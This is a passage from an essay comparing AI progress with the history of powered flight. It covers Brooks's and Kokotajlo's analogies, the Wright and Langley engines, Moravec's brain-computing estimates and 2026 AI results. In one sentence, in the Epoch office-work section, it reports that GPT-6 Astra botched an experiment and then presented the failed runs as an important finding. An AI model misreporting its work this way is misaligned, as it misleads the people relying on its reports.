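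Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel were right that researchers could not achieve good machine translation by adding more rules and dictionary entries. It arrived only after researchers switched to programs that learn from large numbers of translated texts. But Dreyfus also expected the harder kinds of intelligent activity to require computers "of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. The neural networks that now translate between hundreds of languages still run on digital computers.

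An observer in 1965 would have seen a promising start followed by years of disappointment in both fields. The first-step fallacy is a good reason not to assume that early success will continue, but it doesn't help predict whether overcoming the next obstacle will take more of the same or something new.

### Does human-level AI need a rocket?

A commenter on Brooks's essay objected that there are many useful things to build between current AI and human-level AI, whereas there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon. The commenter preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. Chemists once thought that making the molecules of living things required a vital force, but they gradually learned to make increasingly complex ones. On this view, the mind is a machine with parts, and researchers can build some of them before they can build the whole.

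Useful intermediate stages do affect the timing. A rocket that gets halfway to the Moon earns nothing, while an AI system that can do half of an accountant's work can pay for research into the other half. But the commenter admits that such rewards can also encourage people to keep extending an approach that can't reach the goal. Useful stages also don't show that the path is continuous, because aeroplanes were useful at every stage from 1909 onwards without getting any nearer to being able to fly to the Moon.

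*The Mountaineer's Fallacy* describes an opposite mistake, working directly on the real problem without success when work on neighbouring problems might reveal the solution. AlexNet is arguably an example of useful neighbouring work. Its designers wanted to label photographs, and their method's success led other researchers to train large networks on text.

A more serious objection is that Brooks's comparison of human-level AI to reaching the Moon assumes what it needs to prove, that current methods cannot get there. We know that an aeroplane can't fly to the Moon because its wings and engines need air, but there is no comparable proof that deep learning cannot produce human-level AI. Someone who thinks it can might instead compare human-level AI to a flight around the world without landing or refuelling. That would also have seemed absurd in 1903, but Dick Rutan and Jeana Yeager did it in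 December 1986 in a propeller aircraft called Voyager. It took lighter materials and more efficient engines, but no new principle of flight.

Voyager also gives a reason to doubt that goals requiring a new principle take longer to reach. Its flight came 83 years after Kitty Hawk and 17 years after the Moon landing, so the goal that aeroplanes could reach took longer than the one that required rockets. This was possible because rocket engineers started work before aeroplanes had reached their limits. Even if human-level AI needs a new principle, somebody may already be working on it.

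Despite this objection, Brooks's conclusion may still be right for reasons unrelated to flight. Writing in 2021, Mitchell, for example, pointed to AI systems' lack of common sense and their tendency to learn *shortcuts*, statistical patterns that give correct answers in the training data for the wrong reasons and then fail on unfamiliar cases. She noted that researchers disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem or whether something more fundamental was missing. Researchers can test these claims on new systems, which they can't do with an analogy.

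### What AI could do by late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI settled a long-open question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force acting on it. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them, and another 17 hours of work produced a version that a computer could check. According to Quanta Magazine, this resolves one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open.

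The agents had help from people. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and assigned some groups to look for a proof that fluids always stay smooth and others to look for a counterexample. When about 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. The staff also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

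Mathematicians outside OpenAI were working on similar questions. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used an approach devised by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa to prove a related result in August, with help from Anthropic's models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

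Simon's prediction that a computer would prove an important theorem has therefore come true, but after 69 years rather than within the ten he predicted. A program had settled a smaller open question, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. The new proof is strong evidence against the view that deep learning can do only what experts find routine, but weaker evidence against Brooks, because his essay does not say which intellectual tasks correspond to the Moon.

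Mathematics may also suit AI unusually well. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, argues that AI has done best in fields with plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. Feedback is much slower in the search for a cancer cure, because experiments on living things take years. Since people apply AI first where feedback is best, Mukunda expects slower progress on the remaining problems. Bar-Hillel similarly said of translation that researchers had solved the simplest problems first.

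Ordinary office work is a test with less convenient feedback. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The study counts this as a failure because a human still has to find and fix the errors. In one task, GPT-6 Astra was supposed to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then it reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

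In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026). None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that human-level AI has already arrived, at least if "human-level" means able to do nearly all intellectual work.

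That result partly reflects which tasks were left in the test, though. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If an organisation drops tasks once AI can do them, models will keep failing the remaining ones, however many they have mastered.

The scores also show how hard it is to place AI on any path. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, but on the office tasks Hong gives GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A single benchmark index evidently leaves out much of what matters to an employer, whereas an aeroplane's speed and range at least describe what it can do for its users.

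If current AI is an aeroplane in Brooks's sense, there should be some kind of task on which new models stop improving however much their developers refine them. Epoch's results are mixed. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points from one version to the next, while OpenAI's did not rise. A few weeks of data are too little to show whether OpenAI's score has paused or reached a limit. Brooks also gives no rule for deciding when an improved aeroplane has become a rocket. Today's systems are still neural networks trained on data, as in 2020, but they also run code, work through long problems in steps and cooperate in groups of thousands. If such a system reached human level, Brooks could call it a rocket while his critics called it an improved aeroplane.

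Even the end point may be hard to recognise. On 9 November 2026, Mollick (2026) asked in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* whether Anthropic's newest model was an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He answered "almost", because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition is easier to meet than one that requires AI to do nearly all intellectual work, because it leaves out most actual jobs, which also involve other people and the physical world.

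If a system fully meets Mollick's definition in 2027, people who count from the Dartmouth workshop will say that AI took 71 years, close to flight's 66, and that the analogy worked. People who count from AlexNet will say that AI took 15 years and developed more than four times as fast as flight.

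## Engine power and computing power

A forecaster can look at what delayed the invention of the aeroplane instead of counting years. If aeroplanes arrived once engines produced enough power for their weight, human-level AI might arrive once computers are powerful enough, however long that takes. The forecaster would then measure computing power and ignore the 66 years.

Hans Moravec made an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He was trying to make computers see, and he concluded that they were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at such tasks. He thought AI researchers were like people trying to fly without a decent engine. He wrote that flight is extremely difficult with too little power for the weight, but that with enough power "a shingle will fly". Engineers also refine wings faster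 once they have bad aeroplanes to experiment with.

Moravec believed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but had no computers that could run them. They therefore looked for methods that needed less computation, which might not exist. Faster machines would let them try several crude methods, compare the results and improve the best.

He thought engineers could make computers a million times faster in ten years. Progress was far slower, so his failed forecast doesn't show whether speed was the real obstacle. AlexNet's success in 2012 gives his argument some support because it depended on much faster chips, but it also depended on a huge dataset and better training methods.

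For aircraft, the trade-off between power and good design is easy to calculate. An aeroplane in steady, level flight needs an engine power of

P = Wv / (η × L/D)

Here W is the aircraft's weight, v is its airspeed, η is the share of the engine's power that the propellers turn into useful work, and L/D is the aircraft's ratio of lift to drag. With Orville aboard, the Wright Flyer weighed about 750 pounds and flew at about 34 mph, so Wv was 68 horsepower. Its engine supplied about 12, so η × L/D had to be at least 5.7. With 52 horsepower and the same total weight, 1.3 would have been enough, so a powerful engine can make up for very poor wings and propellers.

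### Shorty and Longs

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, developed the argument much further in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021). He wrote part of the essay as two parallel dialogues, one about AI and one about flying machines in the late 1800s. In both, a character called Shorty expects success soon and a character called Longs disagrees.

Shorty argues that birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so people should be able to build winged machines that do the same. Shorty considers engine power and weight the key variables, and expects that once engines match bird muscle's power-to-weight ratio, working out the details should take no more than a few years. In the AI dialogue, Shorty argues that human brains are giant neural networks and that the key variables are size and training time. The largest artificial network at the time was about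 a thousandth the size of a human brain. Once developers can train a network as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime, Shorty expects human-level AI within a few years.

Longs replies that birds flap their wings while the machines have propellers, and that nobody knows how birds soar for long distances or keep their balance. Brains also seem to learn by a different rule than artificial networks do, and they can grow new neurons and need much less data. Longs adds that evolution took billions of generations to produce birds and humans, so inventors might need a similarly long search.

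Kokotajlo guessed that the power-to-weight ratio of engines had determined when people first flew, before looking for data. He found that the Wrights' engine was close to bird muscle on this measure. He then hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect and graph figures for other engines. These engines improved over time and matched bird muscle at about the date of the Wrights' first flight. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade.

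The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many early engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were, and the figure for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo checked the figures for the two best steam engines, which did not need correcting, and thinks better data would not change the overall picture.

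### What the brain's complexity proves

Kokotajlo mainly argues against the claim that AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, efficient and poorly understood. He asks readers to suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for *transformative AI*. The term usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and he notes that sufficiently powerful research tools would qualify.

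Even in that case, he argues, the human brain would look as it does now. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would make birth and movement harder. A childhood ten times longer would make a child much more likely to die before reproducing. Evolution would therefore favour a smaller brain full of instincts and specialised parts, even if a large, simple one could do the same work.

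Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the claim precise:

odds of "hard" after the evidence = odds before × P(complex brain | hard) / P(complex brain | easy)

"Hard" and "easy" refer to building transformative AI. If a complex brain is almost certain in both cases, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Someone who began with even odds should still have even odds after reading a neuroscience textbook. By the same reasoning, the brain's complexity doesn't support Shorty either.

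An objection can still succeed, but it has to show both that transformative AI needs the property in question and that researchers won't work out how to supply it soon after networks reach the required size and training time.

Kokotajlo's example is data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. People learn from much less data than AI does, but this alone doesn't show that AI must match them to work, since aeroplanes fly despite using far more energy than a bird could sustain.

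A better version of the objection is that AI needs too much data to learn the jobs that would make it transformative, such as running a company, leading an army or designing new chips. There is little data for such work. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes, and the world might change before it had learned enough. On this view, researchers have already tried for decades to make AI learn from less data, and networks improve too slowly with size to catch up with people, even if they grow a few hundredfold.

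Kokotajlo considered this a good argument but did not accept it. He had not checked its factual claims and suspected that some were false. He also thought that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency, or that controlling them would take decades to learn. Flying machines turned out not to need that much efficiency, and learning to control them did not take decades.

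There is good evidence that a machine can fly while using energy much less efficiently than a bird. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) multiplied the weight of each animal or machine by the distance it flies and divided by the energy it uses. Using the middle estimates, one joule moves a kilogram of albatross 2.2 metres, a kilogram of Boeing 747 61 centimetres and a kilogram of Wright Flyer about 4 centimetres. The Flyer was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross. After a century of improvement, the 747 was still two to eight times less efficient than an albatross.

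In 2022, AI Impacts added a solar-powered drone, the Airbus Zephyr S, which scores about 50 times better than the albatross. This entry alone changed the headline result to favour machines. But the scores leave out energy collected in flight, which the albatross gets from wind and the Zephyr from sunlight, so this comparison is much looser than the one between the albatross and the 747.

The ranking also depends on whether weight counts. If it doesn't, the monarch butterfly flies about 200 times as far per unit of energy as even the Zephyr. According to *flights of wonder*, a post about the comparison, a monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry. AI Impacts considers all these figures weak evidence of what engineers or evolution could achieve, because the sample is small and none of the animals or machines developed purely to save energy.

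An airline can make up for an inefficient aircraft by buying more fuel, and a developer may be able to make up for inefficient learning by buying more data. But for some tasks, such as running a company through a new kind of crisis, the data doesn't exist. Data efficiency could therefore matter more to AI than energy efficiency did to flight, depending on how much AI can learn from simulations, from its own attempts and from data about other tasks.

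### The better engine that failed to fly

Samuel Langley, whose steam-powered models had flown in 1896, had a far better engine than the Wright brothers did. His assistant Charles Manly built it for the Aerodrome, Langley's full-size aircraft, and first tested it in January 1902, almost two years before the flights at Kitty Hawk. According to Google Arts & Culture, it had the best power-to-weight ratio of any engine in the world until 1906. In later tests it ran for ten hours at a time at 52 horsepower.

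The best figures for the Wrights' engine come from *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, by the engine designer Leonard Hobbs. Orville later calculated that the engine delivered about 12 horsepower at Kitty Hawk. Its weight is less certain because the surviving figures do not always include the same accessories.

| | Wright Flyer | Langley's Aerodrome |
|---|---|---|
| Engine power | about 12 hp | about 52 hp |
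| Engine weight | 140–180 lb | 124 lb |
| Engine weight per horsepower | 12–15 lb | 2.4 lb |
| Aircraft weight without pilot | about 605 lb | about 730 lb |
| Aircraft weight per horsepower | about 50 lb | about 14 lb |
| Propeller thrust when stationary | about 135 lb | about 450 lb |
| Result in 1903 | flew 852 feet | crashed at both launches |

Manly's engine for Langley had five or six times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine. It weighed only about 4 pounds per horsepower, even with its flywheels, radiator, fuel tank and cooling water. The Wrights still flew first, so power for weight was not all that mattered.

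Manly was aboard for both attempts, on 7 October and 8 December 1903. Each time, a catapult on top of a houseboat launched the Aerodrome, which fell into the Potomac. Langley blamed the launching gear, and witnesses reported that part of the aircraft caught on it. Later engineers mostly blame the aircraft. Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* explains that Langley's design became structurally and aerodynamically unsound when he enlarged it to carry a person and a bigger engine. Monash University similarly says he spent too much time on propulsion and too little on the extra stresses.

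Enlarging an aircraft is risky because its weight grows faster than its strength. Doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight but the cross-section of each spar by only four, so every square inch of spar carries twice the load. The Wrights met a similar problem as boys, when they built bigger copies of a toy helicopter that flew worse than the original. In *Wright Brothers Aeroplane* they recall not knowing that a machine twice as large in each dimension would need eight times the power.

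In 1914 the aircraft manufacturer Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights over patents, rebuilt the Aerodrome with stronger wings to show that someone else could have flown first. The original engine by then gave only about 35 horsepower, and the aircraft managed hops of 150 feet or less. It flew for miles after being fitted with an 80-horsepower engine and a modern propeller. The following year his team put back something close to the original support for the rear wings, and the wings folded up during an attempted take-off. Extra power had made up for inefficient wings and propellers, as Moravec would have predicted, but not for structural weakness.

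### What the Wrights did instead

In September 1901 Wilbur Wright lectured to engineers in Chicago. Octave Chanute introduced him and said that engineers had long considered the lack of a light enough motor the great obstacle to flight. In the lecture, published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), Wilbur argued instead that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines but could not yet balance and steer a flying machine. According to Hobbs, he told the engineers that several builders had made motors half as heavy for their power as the one he needed.

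The brothers therefore worked on control first. Lilienthal had steered his gliders by shifting his body, and died after a crash in 1896. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*, the Wrights concluded that this method was inferior and potentially fatal. They twisted the wings instead, so that one side lifted more than the other, and in 1902 they linked the twisting to a movable rudder. A surface in front of the wings controlled pitch. They practised in gliders, which needed no engine, and made hundreds of flights in 1902 alone.

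The Wrights also found that the published data on wings were unreliable. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, and Wilbur told the Chicago engineers that earlier figures for air pressure on curved surfaces appeared to be wrong. They first tested model wings on 6 October, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, by mounting them on a horizontal bicycle wheel. They then built a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end, and measured the lift and drag of about 200 small wings. The results led them to use longer, narrower wings, which had less drag for the same lift.

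The Wrights used the same data to design their propellers, treating each blade as a wing that moves in a circle. The Flyer's two propellers turned roughly three quarters of the engine's power into useful work. When stationary, they gave about 11 pounds of thrust per horsepower, compared with less than 9 for Langley's propellers.

Better wings and propellers reduce the power an aircraft needs, because they raise L/D and η. Control does not appear in the power equation. It was a separate requirement, because an aircraft that nobody can steer will crash however powerful its engine is.

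### Did power fix the decade?

The Langley case shows that a strong engine was not enough, and that skill decided which team succeeded in 1903. Kokotajlo's distinction between who invents a technology and the decade in which it is invented offers a reply. If the Wrights had stayed with bicycles, somebody else would probably have flown within a few years, because engines were improving so quickly that the remaining problems kept getting easier.

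Chanute's introduction to the 1901 lecture supports this. He said that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam motor had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. Manly's 1902 engine weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, 25 times less. If engines improved at a steady rate, their weight per horsepower halved about every three and a half years and would have passed the Wrights' 15 pounds in about 1893. Flight therefore became possible within about the same decade whether it needed an engine as good as Manly's or only as good as the Wrights'.

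Events in Europe also fit. Good engines let pilots there fly without the Wrights' skill, but learning to turn took them longer. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in a crude, boxy aircraft with a 50-horsepower engine, about four times as powerful as the Wrights'. He could barely steer it, and European pilots controlled their aircraft much less well than the Wrights until Wilbur flew in France in 1908.

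The Wrights' own engine is further evidence that engines were no longer holding flight back in 1903. Manufacturers showed little interest in supplying one, so the brothers, who were bicycle makers, designed it themselves, with a target of 8 horsepower. According to Hobbs, they had it running within about two months, despite having a small workshop and hardly any experience with such engines. In less than three years they got about 25 horsepower out of an engine of the same size.

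One weakness in the argument is that Shorty's "few years" after the limiting factor is met could mean two years or nine, depending on when engines became powerful enough. In 1894, the inventor Hiram Maxim's 360-horsepower steam-powered machine briefly lifted off its rails in England, but it had no adequate means of control. If that counts as enough power, the first controlled powered flight came nine years later. If the count starts in 1901, when Wilbur said that suitable engines existed, the delay was two years.

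Bird muscle is not a fixed threshold either, because the power an inventor needs depends on the materials and designs available. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle at its best gives only about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, yet in 1979 Bryan Allen pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel. The aircraft was extremely light and flew slowly, so it needed very little power. Three years earlier, Moravec had used human-powered flight as an example of how difficult flying is without a good engine. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched birds partly because of the state of wings and structures in 1903.

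The Wrights solved control in gliders, so most of the design work was finished when they added an engine. AI researchers cannot easily test a design for a large network on a small computer, because some abilities appear only in large networks. They may therefore have more work left than the Wrights did once they have enough computing power, which would lengthen the delay. But they can also run experiments faster than the Wrights could, and without risking their lives, which would shorten it.

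### From one case to AI

Kokotajlo calls the case of birds and aeroplanes weak evidence for Shorty's view. He would like to see a study of other inventions with an obvious counterpart in nature. Such a study could compare cameras with eyes, or solar panels with leaves. If flight proved typical, he thinks that would be strong evidence that transformative AI is near.

Walking machines would count against the rule. By 1903 engines had far more power for their weight than human muscle, but it took until 2005 for the four-legged robot BigDog to walk over rough ground without a person controlling each leg. Walking also required control, which needed good sensors and fast computers. A forecaster who tracked only engine power would have expected walking machines about a century too early.

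The growth of AI since January 2021 supports part of Kokotajlo's argument. Developers have trained much larger networks on much more data, and AI has gone from writing passable text to settling the Navier–Stokes question. These networks still do not grow new neurons, and they still learn by *backpropagation*, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it. Longs had listed both as differences from the brain, but neither prevented the Navier–Stokes result. Other missing properties may still matter, since the best models in November 2026 did not meet Epoch's standard for its own staff's work.

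Shorty's prediction about timing is harder to check, because Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable connections. Some later models have more than a trillion but use only a small fraction of them for each word, and it is unclear whether to compare the total or that fraction with the brain. Without a definition, we can't tell whether AI has reached the milestone or when Shorty's few years should begin.

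Developers have also changed their methods since 2021, for example by training models to reason through problems in steps, so the progress cannot all be due to computing power. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train a network of 2020 design with 2020 methods and 2026 computing power. If it performed nearly as well as today's systems, that would be much better evidence for Shorty's view than the Wrights' engine is.

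## How fast nervous systems and computers grew

Kokotajlo's argument depends on a way to compare the size of a computer with that of a brain. Moravec, who likened AI without fast computers to flight without a decent engine, worked on this problem from the 1970s onwards. He also concluded that computers gain capacity about ten million times as fast as nervous systems did. At that rate, computers would repeat half a billion years of nervous system growth in about fifty years.

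### Where the ten million comes from

In an April 2000 essay for Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists, Moravec dated the first animals with specialised signalling cells to half a billion years ago. Since then, he wrote, the mass of the largest nervous systems had doubled about every 15 million years, from a fraction of a microgram to several kilograms. The number of doublings between a starting mass m₀ and a final mass m₁ is

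n = log₂(m₁/m₀)

Moravec gave no exact starting mass, but a quarter of a microgram fits his account. The heaviest brain today is the sperm whale's, at up to 9.2 kilograms according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. That is about 37 billion times the starting mass, or 35 doublings. At 15 million years each, 35 doublings take 525 million years. A computer that doubles in capacity every 18 months needs about 52 years for the same number, and one that doubles every year needs 35 years. Dividing 15 million years by 18 months gives the ratio of ten million.

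Later that year, Moravec (2000) got a similar result in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* by matching the number of neurons in animals with the number of bits of memory in common large computers.

| Neurons or bits | Animals | Millions of years ago | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a few hundred | wormlike animals | 570 | 1940 |
| 100,000 | earliest fish | 470 | 1955 |
| a few million | amphibians | 370 | 1965 |
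| hundreds of millions | small mammals | 220 | 1985 |
| several billion | early primates | under 65 | 1995 |
| tens of billions | apes | 30 | 2000 |
| 100 billion | humans | 0 | 2005 (forecast) |

In this comparison, 570 million years of nervous system growth correspond to 65 years of computer growth, a ratio of about nine million. The last date for computers was too early, since 100 billion bits is 12.5 gigabytes and ordinary computers did not have that much memory until the late 2010s. Moving that date to 2018 lowers the ratio only to about seven million.

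Processor speeds give a similar result. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) compares the Intel 8080 chip of 1974, which did about 2,000 arithmetic operations a second, with a recent Core i9, which does at least 677 billion. That is an increase of about 340 million times in five decades. By comparison, the human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 285 million times as many as the 302 in the worm *C. elegans*.

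This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because each comparison divides roughly half a billion years of nervous system evolution by roughly half a century of computing. Almost any measure that grew enormously in both periods would give a ratio of about ten million.

### How much the ratio depends on the dates

In the 1970s, Moravec dated the first neurons to a billion years ago. If the 35 doublings took that long, each took about 29 million years, and the ratio rises to 19 million.

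Recent evidence favours his later date. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, used a *molecular clock*, which uses genetic differences between living species and the ages of fossils to estimate when lineages separated. Earlier clocks gave older dates, but several important fossil sites have turned out to be younger than geologists thought. Using the corrected fossil ages, the 2024 study estimates that the last common ancestor of all living animals lived 599 to 590 million years ago, and the ancestor that insects share with humans 578 to 568 million years ago. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, concludes that nervous systems probably appeared shortly before the Cambrian period began 539 million years ago.

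Biologists still disagree about whether neurons evolved once or twice. The debate is over whether sponges, which have no neurons, or comb jellies, which do, branched off first from other animals, as Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* explains. If comb jellies were first, either neurons evolved twice or the ancestors of sponges lost them. A study of how genes are arranged on chromosomes, *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals*, supports comb jellies. A paper published in November 2025 supported sponges, but other researchers found technical errors in it, and its authors said in January 2026 that they would retract it. The answer hardly matters for Moravec's ratio, because any start between 540 and 600 million years ago puts the ratio between 10 million and 11 million.

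The choice of computer matters more. Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence* that computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. This acceleration did not last. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of graphics chips, the type that trains most AI, doubled only about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips since 2023.

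*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured chips released up to 2025. The chips' speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that suits AI, doubled every 1.43 years, but their memory took more than twice as long to double. The table compares each rate with one doubling every 15 million years.

| What doubled | Doubling time | Ratio to nervous systems | Time for 35 doublings |
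|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power, 1950s–1970s | 2 years | 7.5 million | 70 years |
| Computing power, 1980s | 1.5 years | 10 million | 52 years |
| Computing power, late 1990s | 1 year | 15 million | 35 years |
| Graphics chip performance per dollar, 2006–2021 | 2.5 years | 6 million | 88 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.7 years | 9 million | 60 years |
| Nvidia chip speed, 16-bit, to 2025 | 1.43 years | 10 million | 50 years |
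| Nvidia chip memory, to 2025 | about 3.3 years | 4.5 million | 117 years |
| Computing used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 35 million | 15 years |

Ten million is still a fair middle value. But a forecaster needs years, and the time for 35 doublings ranges from 15 to 117.

### What the largest brains leave out

Brain mass is a poor measure of intelligence. A sperm whale's brain weighs about six times as much as a human's, so a trend in brain mass ends with whales rather than people. Big animals also tend to have big brains. *Brain evolution in Proboscidea (Mammalia, Afrotheria) across the Cenozoic* found that brain and body size mostly grew together in elephants and their extinct relatives, except in two periods when brains grew faster. Some of the brain growth that Moravec measured therefore reflects growth in body size.

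The largest animals of each age are also a selected series, taken from different evolutionary branches, most of which never produced a large brain. Moravec recognised this, and wrote that new designs are as likely to be simpler as more complex. Maximum complexity rises because simple animals face many competitors while the complex end of the range is unexplored. Computers, by contrast, became more powerful because customers paid for more power.

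Even the largest nervous systems did not grow steadily. By Moravec's account, the largest dinosaurs had several billion neurons when mammals were new, and little changed until the dinosaurs died out 65 million years ago. At one doubling every 15 million years, that period of about 155 million years should have produced a thousandfold increase. At his ratio of ten million years of evolution to one year of computing, it corresponds to more than fifteen years without progress in computing.

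A growth rate is also not enough to predict when computers will match a brain. Moravec's table equates one bit with one neuron, but he noted that this pairing is arbitrary. If a neuron were equivalent to a thousand bits, the ratio would stay the same, but every date for computers would be about ten doublings later. He therefore needed a separate estimate of how much computing a piece of brain does.

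### From the retina to the brain

Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and robot-vision programs do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that it detects edges and movement at a million points in an image, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

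1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

This is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Since the brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, he estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

He later called this step a "risky extrapolation". It assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers could imitate it as efficiently. The volumes are also rough. In 2000 he described the retina as two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which would make the brain only about 50,000 times as large.

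Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s he estimated the brain's switching operations and got about 10¹² a second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger, and got 10¹⁴. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶.

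As long as computers improve exponentially, a large error in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power causes a fairly small error in the date when computers match it. If the brain does ten times as much computing as he thought, computers need 3.3 more doublings, which take less than six years at the current rate for AI chips. A hundredfold underestimate adds about eleven years.

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate. A general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to examine as many positions as Deep Blue did, which is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He considered it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured it. The same result would also fit a figure of 3 billion MIPS for the brain if Kasparov used a thousandth of his brainpower.

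### The long stall

On Moravec's scale, the computers that most AI researchers used in 1990 had less computing power than an insect. He attributed this to a "long stall". General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS.

The reason was that AI researchers moved to cheaper machines. According to Moravec, they had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Each generation cost a tenth as much as the last and was about as fast. After 1990 prices stopped falling and power grew, reaching about 500 MIPS by 1998. Over the same years, programs began to read printed text and recognise speech, and robot vehicles drove long distances mostly unaided.

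Chess programs improved from beginner to world champion in about forty years, while much of AI seemed stuck. Chess avoided the stall because companies lent its programmers their fastest machines for the publicity. This supports Moravec's explanation that slow computers held AI back. But brute-force search suits chess better than vision or translation, so faster machines might have helped those fields less.

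If he is right, calendar years are a poor measure of progress even within AI. A count that starts at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 includes thirty years in which the limiting factor hardly eased. It has eased quickly in recent years. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year, so the computing used to train them has grown much faster than chips have improved.

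### What happened to Moravec's forecasts

Moravec made forecasts about hardware and about intelligence, and their results differ.

| Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Human-equivalent computing for $1 million in ten years, and human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade" | Wrong. In the mid-1980s $1 million bought about 100 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of what he expected |
| Late 1970s | A powerful enough supercomputer in 20 years, if AI got the resources of a weapons laboratory | Supercomputers passed his original 10¹² by 1998, but his estimate for the brain was then 10¹⁴ |
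| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ operations a second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Early. Nvidia's P100 chip passed this in 2016 |
| 1997 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000 in the 2020s | Roughly right for arithmetic, wrong for memory |
| 1999 | Robots start to rival human intelligence by 2050 | Still open |

The first forecast failed because he expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. He had also hoped for a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which nobody funded.

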